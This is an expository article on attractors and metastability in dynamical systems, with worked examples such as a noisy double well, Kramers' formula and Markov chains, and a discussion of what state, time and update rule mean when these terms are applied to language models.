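# Attractors and metastable states in neural networks: what the terms mean and how far they apply to language models

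## Attractors, basins and language models: the basic ideas

In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from a range of starting points and does not leave unless something outside disturbs it. Researchers now also use the word for language models. In one widely cited case, Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4, gave them almost no instructions and let them talk. Most of the conversations had moved on to cosmic unity by the thirtieth turn, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty space in place of sentences. Anthropic's 2025 report on the model called this an "attractor state". *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that dialogues of four other models reach a similar state within their first half and stay there.

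Whether "attractor" is the right word for these conversations depends on what the state of a conversation is, what rule carries it from one turn to the next, how many different openings lead to the same ending, and what would happen if nobody ever stopped the exchange. These questions cannot be answered from a transcript alone. Each has an exact version in dynamical systems theory, and the example of a ball in a valley is enough to introduce them.

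### A ball in a double well

The state of a system is everything one must know about it now to determine what it will do next, or at least the probabilities of what it will do next. The update rule turns the present state into the next one, with or without chance. The state of a freely rolling ball is its position and velocity together, because a ball moving left through a given point has a different future from one moving right through it. If the same ball rolls through thick syrup, the slope under it determines its velocity at every moment, so its position is the whole state.

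Take the ball in syrup, write q for its position, and let the height of the ground be U(q) = (q² − 1)²/4. This landscape has two valleys with a hill between them, and physicists call it a double well. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, uses it to compare mechanical systems with language models. The slope of the ground is q³ − q. The ball moves downhill in proportion to the slope, so if time advances in steps of size η, the update rule is

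F(q) = q − η(q³ − q).

With η = 0.1, a ball that starts at q = 0.5 moves to 0.5375, 0.576 and 0.614, and gradually approaches 1. An orbit is a sequence of states like this one, in which the update rule produces each state from the one before.

A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. Here the fixed points are q = −1, q = 0 and q = 1, where the ground is level. The ground has height 0 at −1 and 1, and height 1/4 at 0. To move the ball from one well to the other, noise would have to push it over this barrier of height 1/4.

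The ball could rest at any of the three points, but after a small push it would return only to the two on the valley floors. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small displacement by approximately the slope of the update rule at that point. Differentiating F gives 1 − η(3q² − 1), which for η = 0.1 is 0.8 at both valley floors and 1.1 at the hilltop. A ball slightly off the valley floor therefore loses about a fifth of its displacement at every step, and after ten steps about a tenth of the displacement remains. Near the hilltop, the displacement grows by about a tenth at every step, so even a tiny push eventually sends the ball into one of the valleys.

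When a state consists of many numbers, the Jacobian replaces the slope. It is the table of rates at which each component of the next state changes with each component of the present one. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which the rule stretches or shrinks displacements along particular directions. If an eigenvalue is complex, the displacement also rotates. A fixed point is linearly stable if every eigenvalue lies inside the unit circle, that is, has absolute value below one. A single eigenvalue outside the circle makes the point unstable, even if all the other directions contract strongly.

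Stability concerns only small displacements. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end up there, however far away they begin. If the ball moves continuously, the basin of the right-hand valley is every q above zero. With a step size of 0.1, this is no longer true far up the slope. From q = 3.5, where the ground is very steep, one step carries the ball across the hill to −0.44, and it settles in the left-hand valley. The basin depends on the update rule, so a picture of the landscape does not always reveal it.

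With larger steps, the ball can settle into a repeating cycle instead of coming to rest. At the valley floors the slope of the rule is 1 − 2η, which passes −1 when η reaches 1. Above that value, a ball near a floor overshoots it and lands farther away than it started. Farid ran the rule at η = 1.05 and found that it settles into a sequence of period two. Solving for the two positions gives about 0.87 and 1.09. The slope over a round trip is about 0.6, so a ball that starts close to this sequence settles into it. Such a sequence is called a limit cycle, which is a closed sequence of states that repeats and draws in nearby states. In a finite discrete system, where "nearby" may have no meaning, the term covers any repeating sequence. At η = 1.27 the sequence has period four. Attractors can also be irregular, and near η = 1.6 the ball hops between the valleys without any period.

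### Two strict definitions of an attractor

Mathematicians have never settled on one definition of an attractor. Milnor (1985) reviewed the candidates in *On the Concept of Attractor*. He traced the study of attractors with more than one point to a 1964 paper by Auslander, Bhatia and Seibert, and found that later authors had mostly added some requirement of stability. Two of the definitions matter here, a topological one and Milnor's own.

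The topological definition starts from a trapping region, a closed and bounded region T that the update rule maps into its own interior, so that even states on its edge move inwards. Applying the rule repeatedly to T gives a nested series of smaller regions, and the set of points common to all of them is an attracting set. In the double well with η = 0.1, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 is a trapping region. One step maps it to the interval from 0.5375 to 1.3125, and the next to roughly 0.576 to 1.218. The only point common to all the intervals is q = 1, so the attracting set is that single point.

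An attracting set can be too large to count as an attractor. The interval from −1.5 to 1.5 is also a trapping region, and its attracting set is the whole interval from −1 to 1, including the unstable hilltop, even though almost every ball that starts in the region ends at −1 or 1. For this reason Milnor (2006), in *Attractor*, reserves the word for an attracting set that contains a dense orbit, one that comes arbitrarily close to every part of the set. The point q = 1 trivially contains such an orbit, but the interval from −1 to 1 does not. So even if a system always ends up in some broad region, that region may contain several separate attractors.

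A trapping region remains a trapping region if the rule is slightly wrong. F maps every point in the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 to a point inside the interval, at least 0.0375 from either end. Any other continuous rule that differs from F by less than that amount everywhere in the interval therefore has the same trapping region, with an attracting set inside it. The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) prove more generally that a small enough change of rule can make a compact attracting set much smaller, but cannot make it vanish or become much larger.

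Milnor's 1985 definition replaces the trap with two conditions on where typical starting points go. A closed set A is an attractor if it meets both. First, the set of starting points whose orbits converge to A must have positive measure (length, area or volume, depending on the dimension), so a random starting point has a positive chance of converging to A. Second, no smaller closed subset of A may attract the same starting points, apart from a set of measure zero. This keeps unnecessary parts out of A. The definition does not require points near A to stay near A.

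Each valley floor in the double well is an attractor under both definitions, but Milnor gives a simple case where the definitions disagree. A point on a circle at angle θ moves forward by 1 − cos θ radians at each step. The step length is zero at θ = 0 and positive everywhere else, so the point travels in one direction, slows as it approaches θ = 0 from behind, and never passes it. Every starting point on the circle converges to θ = 0, so θ = 0 is an attractor in Milnor's sense and its basin is the whole circle.

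However, the fixed point at θ = 0 has no trapping region around it. A point that starts slightly ahead of it, at 0.01 for example, moves away slowly for the first couple of hundred steps, then quickly, and returns only after going round the entire circle. For a circle map of the same kind, *Locally topologically generic diffeomorphisms with Lyapunov unstable Milnor attractors* (2016) notes that the topological definition leaves two choices: either the system has no attractor, or the attractor is the whole circle. The test for linear stability is inconclusive at θ = 0 because the slope of the rule there is exactly 1. The disagreement cannot arise at a linearly stable fixed point of a smooth invertible system because, as *Unstable Attractors* points out, such a point always has a neighbourhood inside its basin.

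The 2016 paper proves that in some regions of the space of all smooth invertible maps, even the typical map has a Milnor attractor from which nearby points wander off. *Unstable Attractors* finds examples in networks of oscillators that exchange delayed pulses, a much less artificial setting than a point on a circle.

Which definition is better depends on what one wants to know. Milnor argues for the weaker one because requiring stability can leave no way of saying where most orbits go, while under his definition every smooth system on a compact space has at least one attractor. Since that existence is guaranteed, saying only that such a system has an attractor gives almost no information. For example, if each step turns the circle by the same irrational fraction of a full turn, the attractor is the whole circle, and no points lie outside it to be attracted. A useful claim has to add which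 set the attractor is, how small it is and how much of the state space leads to it. The topological definition is safer for predicting behaviour after a disturbance, because under Milnor's even the smallest push may send the system away from the attractor.

### Attractors and places that a system often visits

Both definitions require an attractor to be invariant, meaning that the update rule maps the set exactly onto itself, so an orbit that starts inside stays inside. Both also require it to attract orbits from more than exceptional starting points. The topological definition requires attraction from a whole neighbourhood, while Milnor's requires it from a set of positive measure. In both, convergence means that the distance to the set tends to zero as the number of steps goes to infinity.

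A place that a system often visits need not satisfy any of this. If each step in the circle example is 1.001 − cos θ instead of 1 − cos θ, the point θ = 0 moves by a thousandth of a radian and is no longer a fixed point. Yet a full trip round the circle takes roughly 140 steps, and all but a few of them are within half a radian of θ = 0. An observer who looked at random moments would nearly always find the system there, and one who watched for only fifty steps might see it approach but not leave. Milnor points out that an attractor that disappears under a small change of the rule leaves behind a region where orbits stay for a long time, and that if this time is long enough, it may be hard in practice to tell the region from a real attractor.

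Even over infinite time, the places an orbit visits most often can differ from the set it converges to. Milnor describes a map of an interval, found by Hofbauer and Keller, in which almost every orbit spends nearly all of its time close to one repelling fixed point but converges to a much larger set. A separate notion, the statistical attractor, ignores excursions if they are rare enough. *On Ilyashenko's Statistical Attractors* (2011) shows that statistical attractors are in general thinner sets than Milnor's. Such differences may be unusual, since *Observable Dynamics and the Generic Coincidence of Milnor, Statistical, and Physical Attractors* (2025) reports that the notions coincide for generic systems, meaning most systems in a large class. They could still differ for a particular system.

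The everyday sense of "attractor" can also mislead. *Attraction and Repulsion* describes a group of evolutionary biologists who objected strongly to the word because to them it implied a purposeful mechanism steering evolution. In mathematics, the word describes where typical orbits go and doesn't imply that the attractor exerts a force. Calling an ending of a chatbot's conversations an attractor therefore doesn't explain why they end that way or imply anything about what the model wants.

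Researchers who apply the term "attractor" to language models often deliberately use it loosely. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics with copies of themselves for 20 turns and found that each model's last replies cluster in a region of its own. They call these regions "attractor-like basins", by analogy with the mathematical term. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which studies models that repeatedly receive their own output, likewise disclaims the idea that such a loop is a smooth dynamical system in the strict sense. The looser use is reasonable as long as nobody draws conclusions from it that require the strict sense, above all that the system will stay where it is or return after a disturbance.

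### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words such as "ing". Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model still used in many experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A model's context is the text available to it when it chooses the next token. The context starts as the user's prompt and grows by one token at a time as the model writes.

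To choose a token, the model converts every token of the context into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically between six and about a hundred. Each layer computes a correction to every list and adds it on. Part of the correction comes from attention, an operation that brings information from the lists for earlier tokens into the list for a given token. The model then uses the final list at the last position to compute one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

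The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If token y has logit z(y), its probability is

p(y) = exp(z(y)/T) / Σ exp(z(y′)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose that only two tokens are in play and that their logits differ by 2. At T = 1 the better-scoring token has a probability of about 88 percent. At T = 0.5 this rises to 98 percent, and at T = 2 it falls to 73. Higher temperatures mean more randomness, and only the differences between logits matter: adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing.

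The numbers inside the layers that determine all these computations are the model's weights, of which there are millions to billions. Training sets them. The model receives existing text and assigns a probability to each actual next token, and the loss is the average of −log p over those tokens, so a good prediction makes it small. Each training step then changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its plainest form, gradient descent, the rule is

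θ → θ − η∇L(θ),

with θ for the weights, L for the loss and ∇L for its slope in every direction at once. This is the rule for the ball in syrup, with the loss as the landscape and billions of coordinates in place of one. In practice each step estimates the slope from a small random batch of text, which adds noise, and the popular optimisers also rescale the steps. Once training has ended the weights stay as they are, and writing a reply does not alter them.

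When the model writes, it draws a token from the softmax probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the whole computation again on the longer text. In the limit of zero temperature, it always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Each context then has exactly one continuation, just as the ball has exactly one path from a given start. At any higher temperature, the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, unless the sampler discards the unlikely ones beforehand. The context then determines only the probabilities of the next token, so a text that would repeat itself forever under greedy decoding can break out of the loop at any new token.

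## How metastability is defined and measured

A metastable state is a set of states that a system eventually leaves, but only after a time much longer than it needs to settle inside the set. An undisturbed system never leaves an attractor, so the phrase "metastable attractor" contradicts itself if taken literally. The phrase makes sense if the set is an attractor of the system without noise and is metastable in the same system with noise. People usually use it to mean something like a loop that would last forever under greedy decoding but eventually ends at a higher temperature.

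### The double well with noise

To add noise to the ball in the double well, give it a random kick at every step:

q → q − η(q³ − q) + √(2ηD) ξ.

Here ξ is a fresh random number from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and D is the noise intensity. With η = 0.1 and D = 0.05, a typical kick has size 0.1. A ball in the right-hand valley now jitters around q = 1 instead of coming to rest. Because a normal distribution has no largest value, a run of kicks to the left eventually carries the ball over the hill. Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability*, use the same picture to explain how noise turns stable equilibria into metastable regions. Neither valley floor is an attractor of the noisy system, because the ball does not stay near either for good. The time it spends in a valley before leaving is its residence time.

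Noise cannot push the ball out of the trapping region from 0.5 to 1.5 if no kick can exceed the region's margin of 0.0375. Whether an exit is rare or impossible therefore depends on the largest kick the noise can produce. A language model's sampler can likewise make an exit impossible by discarding unlikely tokens, if one of those tokens was the only way out.

### Kramers' formula

How long does the ball stay? Let w(q) be the average time that a ball starting at q needs to reach the left-hand valley floor. During a short time dt the ball moves a little, and from its new position it still needs w(q) − dt on average. For very small steps, this condition becomes the equation Dw″ − U′w′ = −1. For a start on the right-hand valley floor, its solution is

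w(1) = (1/D) ∫ dz ∫ dy exp([U(z) − U(y)]/D),

where z runs from −1 to 1 and y from z to infinity. If D is small, almost the whole integral comes from values of z near the hilltop and values of y near the right-hand valley floor, where the exponent is largest. Replacing the landscape by a parabola at each of these two places gives Kramers' formula:

mean time ≈ 2π / √(U″(1) · |U″(0)|) · exp(ΔU/D).

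ΔU is the barrier that noise must overcome for the system to leave. Here it is the height of the hill above the valley floor, 1/4. The curvatures are 2 at the floor and −1 at the hilltop, so the mean time to leave is about 4.44 · exp(0.25/D).

Berglund (2011) derives the formula this way in *Kramers' law* and reviews its history. Van 't Hoff proposed the exponential factor for chemical reactions and Arrhenius gave it a physical justification, but mathematicians did not fully prove the version for several dimensions until 2004. In that version, the wait also depends on the shape of the pass between two valleys, and is shorter when the pass is broader.

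At D = 0.1, the formula gives a mean time of about 54. Halving the noise to 0.05 raises this to about 660, and halving it again raises it to about 98,000, because each halving squares the exponential factor, from 12 to 148 to 22,000. The time the ball needs to settle in the valley hardly changes. At all three noise levels, a small displacement shrinks to about a third of its size in half a time unit, so at D = 0.05 the ball stays more than a thousand times longer than it takes to settle. Farid checked the formula by simulating 400 balls at each of several noise levels. The drop in escape rate as the noise decreased implied a barrier of 0.23, close to the true 0.25.

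The same exponential makes long residence times hard to predict. At D = 0.025, a barrier ten percent higher would make the wait 2.7 times as long. A small error in estimating the barrier, or a small change in the system that alters it, can mean a wait of days instead of hours.

The measured residence time also depends on what counts as leaving. Kramers' time is the mean time the ball takes to reach the floor of the other valley. A ball that has just reached the hilltop has an even chance of falling back, so counting the first touch of the hilltop as an exit gives a mean residence time about half as long.

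Individual residence times vary widely around the mean. In Berglund's sketch of the proof, this is because the ball repeatedly starts to leave the valley, usually falls back and settles near the floor again, and each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. If each attempt has the same small probability of success, the residence time is approximately exponentially distributed. About 37 percent of the balls then stay longer than the mean, and about 5 percent leave within the first twentieth of it. A ball that has already stayed for a long time is as likely to leave in the next minute as one that has just settled.

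With more than two wells, even a correct mean time to reach the deepest well can be a poor guide to how long a typical run takes. Berglund describes a landscape with three wells in which a ball starting in the shallowest almost always reaches the deepest without visiting the third. In the rare runs when it falls into the third well, it stays there so long that these runs determine the mean.

### Barriers without an energy function

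Kramers' formula needs a landscape U, and many systems do not have one. Suppose a ball on a plane moves according to

dx/dt = −x + ωy, dy/dt = −y − ωx.

The ball spirals into the origin. On a round trip in the direction of the spiral, the force would push it forward all the way. No landscape can produce such a force, because a ball that returns to its starting point on a hillside ends at the same height. The origin still attracts the ball, and noise can still drive it away.

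Freidlin and Wentzell solved this problem by giving a cost to paths instead of a height to points. Let f be the velocity that the noiseless rule assigns to each position. A path φ(t) has the cost

I(φ) = ½ ∫ |dφ/dt − f(φ)|² dt.

Each path has an action I, which is zero if the path follows the rule and increases with every departure from it. For weak noise, the probability that the system closely follows a given path is roughly exp(−I/2D). The quasi-potential of a point is the smallest action of any path to it from the attractor, whatever the path's duration. If V is the lowest quasi-potential on the edge of a set around the attractor, the mean time to leave the set grows like exp(V/2D). In a landscape, V is twice the barrier height, which gives the exponential factor in Kramers' formula.

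For the spiralling ball, the quasi-potential at distance r from the origin is r², whatever the value of ω. The mean time to leave a disc of radius r therefore grows like exp(r²/2D), and the most likely path out is also a spiral. So a system can have a definite barrier without an energy function. The method gives only the exponent, not the factor in front of it. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) extends the Eyring-Kramers formula, which includes that factor, to systems of this kind.

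When a system has many coordinates, the most likely escape path can be very hard to find. An alternative is to measure residence times at several noise levels and plot their logarithm against 1/D. If the system escapes over a fixed barrier, the points fall on a straight line at low noise, and the slope is the barrier height. Farid applies the same reasoning to repetition loops in language models, treating the sampling temperature as the noise and the logit gap as the barrier. The logit gap is the difference between the model's score for the token that continues the loop and its score for a competing token.

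### Metastability in a Markov chain

A model that chooses one token at a time moves in jumps, so the Markov chain version of metastability suits it better than the picture of a rolling ball. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose a chain has two states, A and B, and at each step it leaves A with probability 0.001 and B with probability 0.004. Each visit to A lasts 1,000 steps on average and each visit to B lasts 250, so in the long run the chain spends 80 percent of its time in A.

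If many copies of this chain start in A, the share of them still or again in A after n steps is

0.8 + 0.2 · 0.995ⁿ.

The number 0.995 is the second eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. The first is always 1 and corresponds to the long-run shares, which stay the same from step to step. Any deviation from these shares shrinks by half a percent per step, so about 37 percent of it remains after 200 steps, which is the chain's relaxation time.

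Suppose an observer starts the chain in A and watches it for 30 steps. The probability of seeing no exit is 0.999³⁰, or 97 percent. If the exit probability were zero instead of 0.001, A would be an absorbing class, a set of states that a chain can enter but never leave, and the observer would also see no exit. Seeing no exit in 30 steps therefore doesn't establish whether A is an attractor or a metastable state. It is also weak evidence of a long residence time. Even with an exit probability of 9.5 percent per step, one run in twenty would last 30 steps without an exit, so the observer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only mean residence times below about ten steps.

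Repeating the experiment helps. A hundred runs of 30 steps contain 3,000 chances to leave, and the probability of seeing no exit is only 5 percent. But these are all early steps, so they are evidence about later steps only if the exit probability stays constant. If leaving becomes easier or harder later on, no number of short runs can show it.

The definition of a metastable state compares the time the chain stays in a set of states with the time it needs to settle inside that set. The 250 steps this chain stays in B should therefore not be compared with the whole chain's relaxation time of 200 steps, which measures how fast the shares of A and B level off and so depends on the exits themselves. To include settling inside each set, we can split A into two states, A1 and A2, between which the chain switches with probability 0.1 per step, and split B in the same way. The total exit probabilities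 stay the same, and a chain that leaves one pair is equally likely to enter either half of the other. The eigenvalues are now 1, 0.995, 0.799 and 0.796. The last two belong to the switching within each pair, where deviations fade in about five steps. The wide gap between 0.995 and 0.799 separates the slow movement between the pairs from the fast movement inside them, and such a gap in the eigenvalue spectrum is the usual mathematical sign of metastability.

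Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues, in *Metastability and low lying spectra in reversible Markov chains*, make the connection between metastable sets and eigenvalues near 1 precise. They choose one representative state for each metastable set and impose two conditions. From any state, the chain must have a reasonable chance of reaching a representative before it returns to where it started. From one representative, its chance of reaching another before returning must be much smaller. With A1 and B1 as representatives in the example, the chance in the first condition is at least 0.1, and the chances in the second are about 0.002 and 0.008. Under some further assumptions, they prove that each metastable set except the most stable one has its own eigenvalue just below 1. The eigenvalue's distance from 1 is approximately one divided by the chain's mean time to move from that set to a more stable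 one. In the example, this distance is 0.005, while one divided by the 250 steps in B is 0.004. The match is rough because the theorem assumes that the sets differ greatly in stability, and A is only four times as stable as B. Berglund reports the corresponding result for landscapes, where n valleys give n exponentially small rates, one of them zero.

The system's behaviour while it stays in the set can also be described exactly. Suppose many copies of the chain start in the set and each is discarded when it leaves. If the chain is finite and can move between all the states of the set, the distribution of the remaining copies eventually stops changing. This limit is called the quasi-stationary distribution. Bianchi and Gaudillière (2011), in *Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures*, use it as one of two candidate definitions of a metastable state. The other is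 the long-run distribution restricted to the set. If a system starts in the quasi-stationary distribution, its exit time is exactly exponentially distributed. The two distributions are nearly the same if the system leaves the set much more slowly than it would settle if it could not leave. For A1 and A2, the exit rate is 0.001 and the settling rate is 0.2, a ratio of 1 to 200. A metastable state can therefore include widely varied behaviour, provided that the system runs through it quickly compared with the time it stays in the set.

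*Metastability and small eigenvalues in Markov chains* calls a precise definition "a rather tricky business". One reason is that what counts as metastable depends on the time-scale. *Metastable Markov chains* (2018) defines a chain as metastable only relative to a chosen time-scale and division of the states into valleys, and notes that one chain may have several such descriptions. For example, two shallow valleys inside a larger one count as separate metastable states over an hour but as a single state over a year.

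Physicists sometimes use a stricter definition. Bianchi and Gaudillière begin with Lebowitz and Penrose's criteria: the system is in a single phase, takes a long time to leave it, and is unlikely to return once it has left. Freezing fog meets all three. Its droplets stay liquid until they hit a tree, then turn to ice and do not melt until the weather changes. State A in the two-state chain fails the last criterion because the chain keeps returning to it. Anyone who calls a system's behaviour metastable should therefore say whether they expect that behaviour to return after it ends.

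The exact links between eigenvalues and exit times in both papers apply to reversible chains, which look statistically the same when run backwards. A process that only adds words to a text is not reversible. Comparing residence time with settling time still makes sense for such a process, but the formulas may not apply.

### Slow passage without a well

A system can also stay near one place for a long time without a well to hold it. In the double well without noise, a ball at distance δ from the top of the hill moves away at a speed proportional to δ. It takes about ln(1/δ) time units to move well away, or about 14 for δ = 0.000001. A fixed point that attracts in some directions and repels in others is called a saddle. Trajectories approach it along the attracting directions, slow down near it, and then leave along a repelling direction.

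Saddles can also form a chain in which the path out of one leads to the next. If the chain closes into a loop and attracts nearby trajectories, the system repeatedly passes near the saddles in the same order. Rossi and colleagues show an example from a noise-free model of three coupled neurons, in which each stay near a saddle is longer than the last because the trajectory comes ever closer to the saddles.

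A ghost is the slow region left where a fixed point has just vanished. The standard example, which Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, work through, is

dx/dt = μ + x².

For negative μ this system has two fixed points, one stable and one unstable. As μ rises to zero they approach each other and merge, and for positive μ there are none. But when μ is positive and small, x still moves very slowly near zero. It takes a time of π/√μ to travel from far left to far right, which is about 31 for μ = 0.01 and 314 for μ = 0.0001. The point that moves round a circle in steps of 1.001 − cos θ slows down for the same reason. Near θ = 0 its step is about 0.001 + θ²/2, and the same calculation gives the 140 steps of its round trip.

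A limit cycle can also leave a ghost. Rossi and colleagues describe a chaotic system that looks periodic for long stretches because, at slightly different settings, it would have a stable periodic orbit in the same region of state space. A system can therefore repeat regularly for a long time without having a limit cycle at its current settings.

Koch and Nandan note that no definition of a ghost is generally accepted, and they propose one with three conditions. First, the system's speed has a nonzero minimum within a small region. Second, no trajectory stays in that region forever. Third, at some nearby parameter setting, the slow point becomes an actual fixed point of the kind formed when two fixed points merge. Most long transients probably satisfy the first two conditions, so identifying a ghost requires changing the parameters and finding the fixed point.

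Changing the noise also helps to tell these mechanisms apart. Lowering the noise lengthens the stay exponentially in a well, but only logarithmically near a saddle. In the double well, halving D adds about a third of a time unit to the stay at the hilltop, but it can multiply the wait in the valley by 12 or by 148. Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2023), in *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems*, compared a saddle and a ghost in simulations with 30 runs per noise level. The time spent in the slow region fell steadily near the saddle as the noise increased, but near the ghost it stayed almost constant while the noise grew by two orders of magnitude.

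The distribution of residence times is a weaker clue. Rossi and colleagues note that in some chaotic systems, two regions that used to be separate attractors have merged into one attractor, and the trajectory wanders in each region for a long time before it passes through the narrow route to the other. The residence times are exponentially distributed, as in a noisy double well, even though the system has no noise.

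### Metastability without attractors

In a large part of neuroscience, metastability refers to behaviour of the second kind, with no wells. The usage goes back to work by the neuroscientist J. A. Scott Kelso and colleagues on how people coordinate movements. Participants flexed an index finger off the beat of a metronome. As the metronome sped up, they switched to moving on the beat, then kept only roughly in time, and finally lost the beat. In Kelso and colleagues' 1990 model, moving on the beat is at first a stable fixed point. At a critical frequency, it collides with an unstable fixed point and both vanish. No attractor is left, but the finger's drift relative to the beat still slows whenever it comes near the ghost of the old fixed point.

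Hancock, Rosas and colleagues build their definition on such cases in *Metastability demystified*, a review that Kelso co-wrote. They call a system metastable if its landscape has regions that attract in some directions and repel in others. The system approaches one such region, lingers and moves on by itself. They compare this to a children's slide with a nearly flat stretch. If a system has several real attractors and hops between them because of noise, they call it multistable, not metastable. They describe the idea that metastability requires noise as a common misconception. Their definition therefore excludes the noisy double well, the standard example of metastability in physics and probability theory.

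Other neuroscientists use "metastability" in nearly the opposite way. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (Mazzucato, 2022) reviews a theory of "metastable attractors", in which noise drives a neural circuit from one attractor to the next. Some of the evidence comes from rats waiting at a port for a reward. Groups of neurons in a brain area involved in planning movements fired in patterns that lasted from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds, much longer than the time constants of single neurons. The durations varied widely, with a long tail, as expected if each pattern ended at random. But chaotic systems can produce such tails without noise, so the durations alone don't show that noise drives the transitions.

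Rossi and colleagues propose a definition wide enough to cover both groups. They call a region metastable if it is almost invariant, meaning that a trajectory inside it has a high probability of still being there some time later. The definition applies regardless of what moves the trajectory out. They accept that no objective threshold separates a long stay from a short one, and that the choice of threshold depends on the application.

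The choice of definition matters because people draw conclusions from the word "metastable". Under the wide definition, they can conclude only that the system stays for a long time and then leaves. If noise drives the system out of a well, they can also conclude that it tends to return after a small disturbance, that less noise makes it stay longer, and that without noise it never leaves. A system that passes a saddle or a ghost leaves even without noise, and after a disturbance it may continue on its way instead of returning. Less noise lengthens the stay only slightly near a saddle and hardly at all near a ghost. A person who wants to keep a system where it is can reduce the noise if it sits in a well, but near a ghost they would have to change the rule that governs the system.

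Under Hancock and colleagues' definition, a metastable system has only saddles and no attractors. But they also list, as a route to metastability, a chaotic system that moves between Milnor attractors, which repel some nearby trajectories. These statements are consistent only if the definition uses "attractor" in a stricter sense than Milnor's, one that requires stability.

Observation alone rarely shows which meaning of metastability applies. Neuroscientists often measure how much the synchrony between brain regions varies over time and treat a high value as a sign of metastability, but saddles, noise-driven hopping between attractors and random fluctuation can all produce the same value. Intervening is more informative. In a language model, greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling. If the model still leaves a pattern of behaviour, the exit doesn't require sampling noise. If it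 stays throughout the observation, the pattern may be a well or a ghost with a very long passage, and telling them apart requires measuring how the residence time changes with the sampling temperature.

### What a claim of metastability must specify

In one sense of the term, a system is metastable if it stays in a set of states for much longer than it takes to settle within that set. Anyone who calls a system metastable in this sense must specify the state of the system, the set, the source of the noise, the settling time within the set and the residence time. If the claim is that the system leaves without noise, the source of the noise must be given as "none". The entries for the two worked examples are as follows.

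| | Noisy double well, D = 0.05 | Four-state chain |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position q of the ball | The one of the four states that the chain occupies |
| Set | Right-hand valley, until the ball reaches the other valley floor | A1 and A2 together |
| Source of noise | Random kicks from a normal distribution | Random choice of the next state |
| Settling time | About 0.5 time units | About 5 steps |
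| Mean residence time | About 660 time units | 1,000 steps |

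## What the state, the time and the update rule are in a language model

Saying that a language model is in an attractor has no definite meaning until someone specifies the state, the unit of time and the update rule. One model is part of several dynamical systems, in which the state can be the activations in its layers, its weights, the text written so far, or everything a chat program stores between replies. An attractor in one of these systems need not correspond to anything in the others.

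### Layers, training steps and tokens

Farid describes a language model as three nested iterations. The innermost runs through the layers. Its state x consists of one list of numbers for every token in the context, its time is the layer number l, and each layer adds a correction:

x → x + fₗ(x), for l = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the last layer.

The update rule has a subscript because every layer has its own weights, so the rule changes from step to step. The computation also stops at the last layer. The ball in the double well followed the same rule at every step, so one could apply it indefinitely and ask where the ball ended up. The definitions of an attractor refer to a limit of infinitely many steps, which the iteration over layers does not have. One can still ask whether nearby states move closer together between the first layer and the last.

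In training, the state is the list of weights θ, and one unit of time is one training step:

θ → θ − ηₜPₜ∇L(θ; Bₜ).

Bₜ is the batch of text used at step t, ηₜ is the step size, and Pₜ is the rescaling that the optimiser applies. In plain gradient descent Pₜ changes nothing. Adam computes Pₜ from running averages over earlier steps, so two runs with equal weights but different averages will take different steps. Strictly, the state of a run with Adam includes these averages as well as the weights. The rule also changes over time if the step size follows a schedule.

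In generation, the state is the context s, and one unit of time is one token:

draw y from softmax(z(s)/T), then s → (s, y).

Here z(s) is the logits the model computes from the context. The weights stay fixed, so the rule is the same at every step. This makes generation the closest of the three to the textbook setting, and most claims about attractors in language models are about generation.

The iterations are nested because each generated token requires a full pass through the layers, using weights produced by training. A result about one iteration does not carry over to another. For example, the last layer's numbers only determine the probabilities of the next token and are not fed back into the first layer. The model then starts again from the text with the new token added. Even if the layers pulled many different contexts towards similar numbers, the texts could still diverge.

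### Whole replies

Chat programs add an outer loop in which each step is a whole reply, often hundreds of tokens long. The state is everything the software keeps from one reply to the next, including hidden instructions and any notes or files that the model can reopen. The update rule is the model and the software together, because the software determines which parts of the stored text the model receives next.

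Suppose someone repeatedly asks a model to improve a paragraph. One program appends every version to a growing conversation, a second sends only the latest version, and a third sends the last four. The second program's state is a single paragraph, so the process can return to an earlier state and repeat itself, whereas the first program's state grows at every step and never recurs. An attractor that exists with one program may therefore be missing with another, even though the model's weights are the same. Researchers have tested this by changing which versions the program keeps while using the same model.

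When two copies of a model talk to each other, the state includes both contexts and whose turn it is. Each copy has its own instructions and receives the other's messages as if a user had written them. The latest message is an observable, a quantity computed from the state that usually carries less information than the state. The messages may stop changing while the contexts keep growing.

### Why a single token is not the state

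The post *Simulators seminar sequence 2 semiotic physics*, an early attempt to apply dynamical systems theory to language models, called each token a state and the text a trajectory. Several commenters objected, and one gave the example of a text listing the digits of pi, 3.14159. The first 1 is followed by a 4 and the second by a 5, so the latest token does not determine the next one or even its probabilities, which depend on the whole context. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) formally treats a model with a limited window as a Markov chain whose state is the whole window instead of a single token.

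The model computes its internal numbers from the context with fixed weights, so the context determines them. The context can therefore be the state even if the text shows only a small part of what the model represents internally, which also worried the commenter who gave the pi example. A story may never mention the colour of a princess's dress, for instance, even if something inside the model corresponds to blue. The state must be the full context, including any instructions or reasoning that a product hides from the user. If some of it is hidden, the visible transcript is only an observable.

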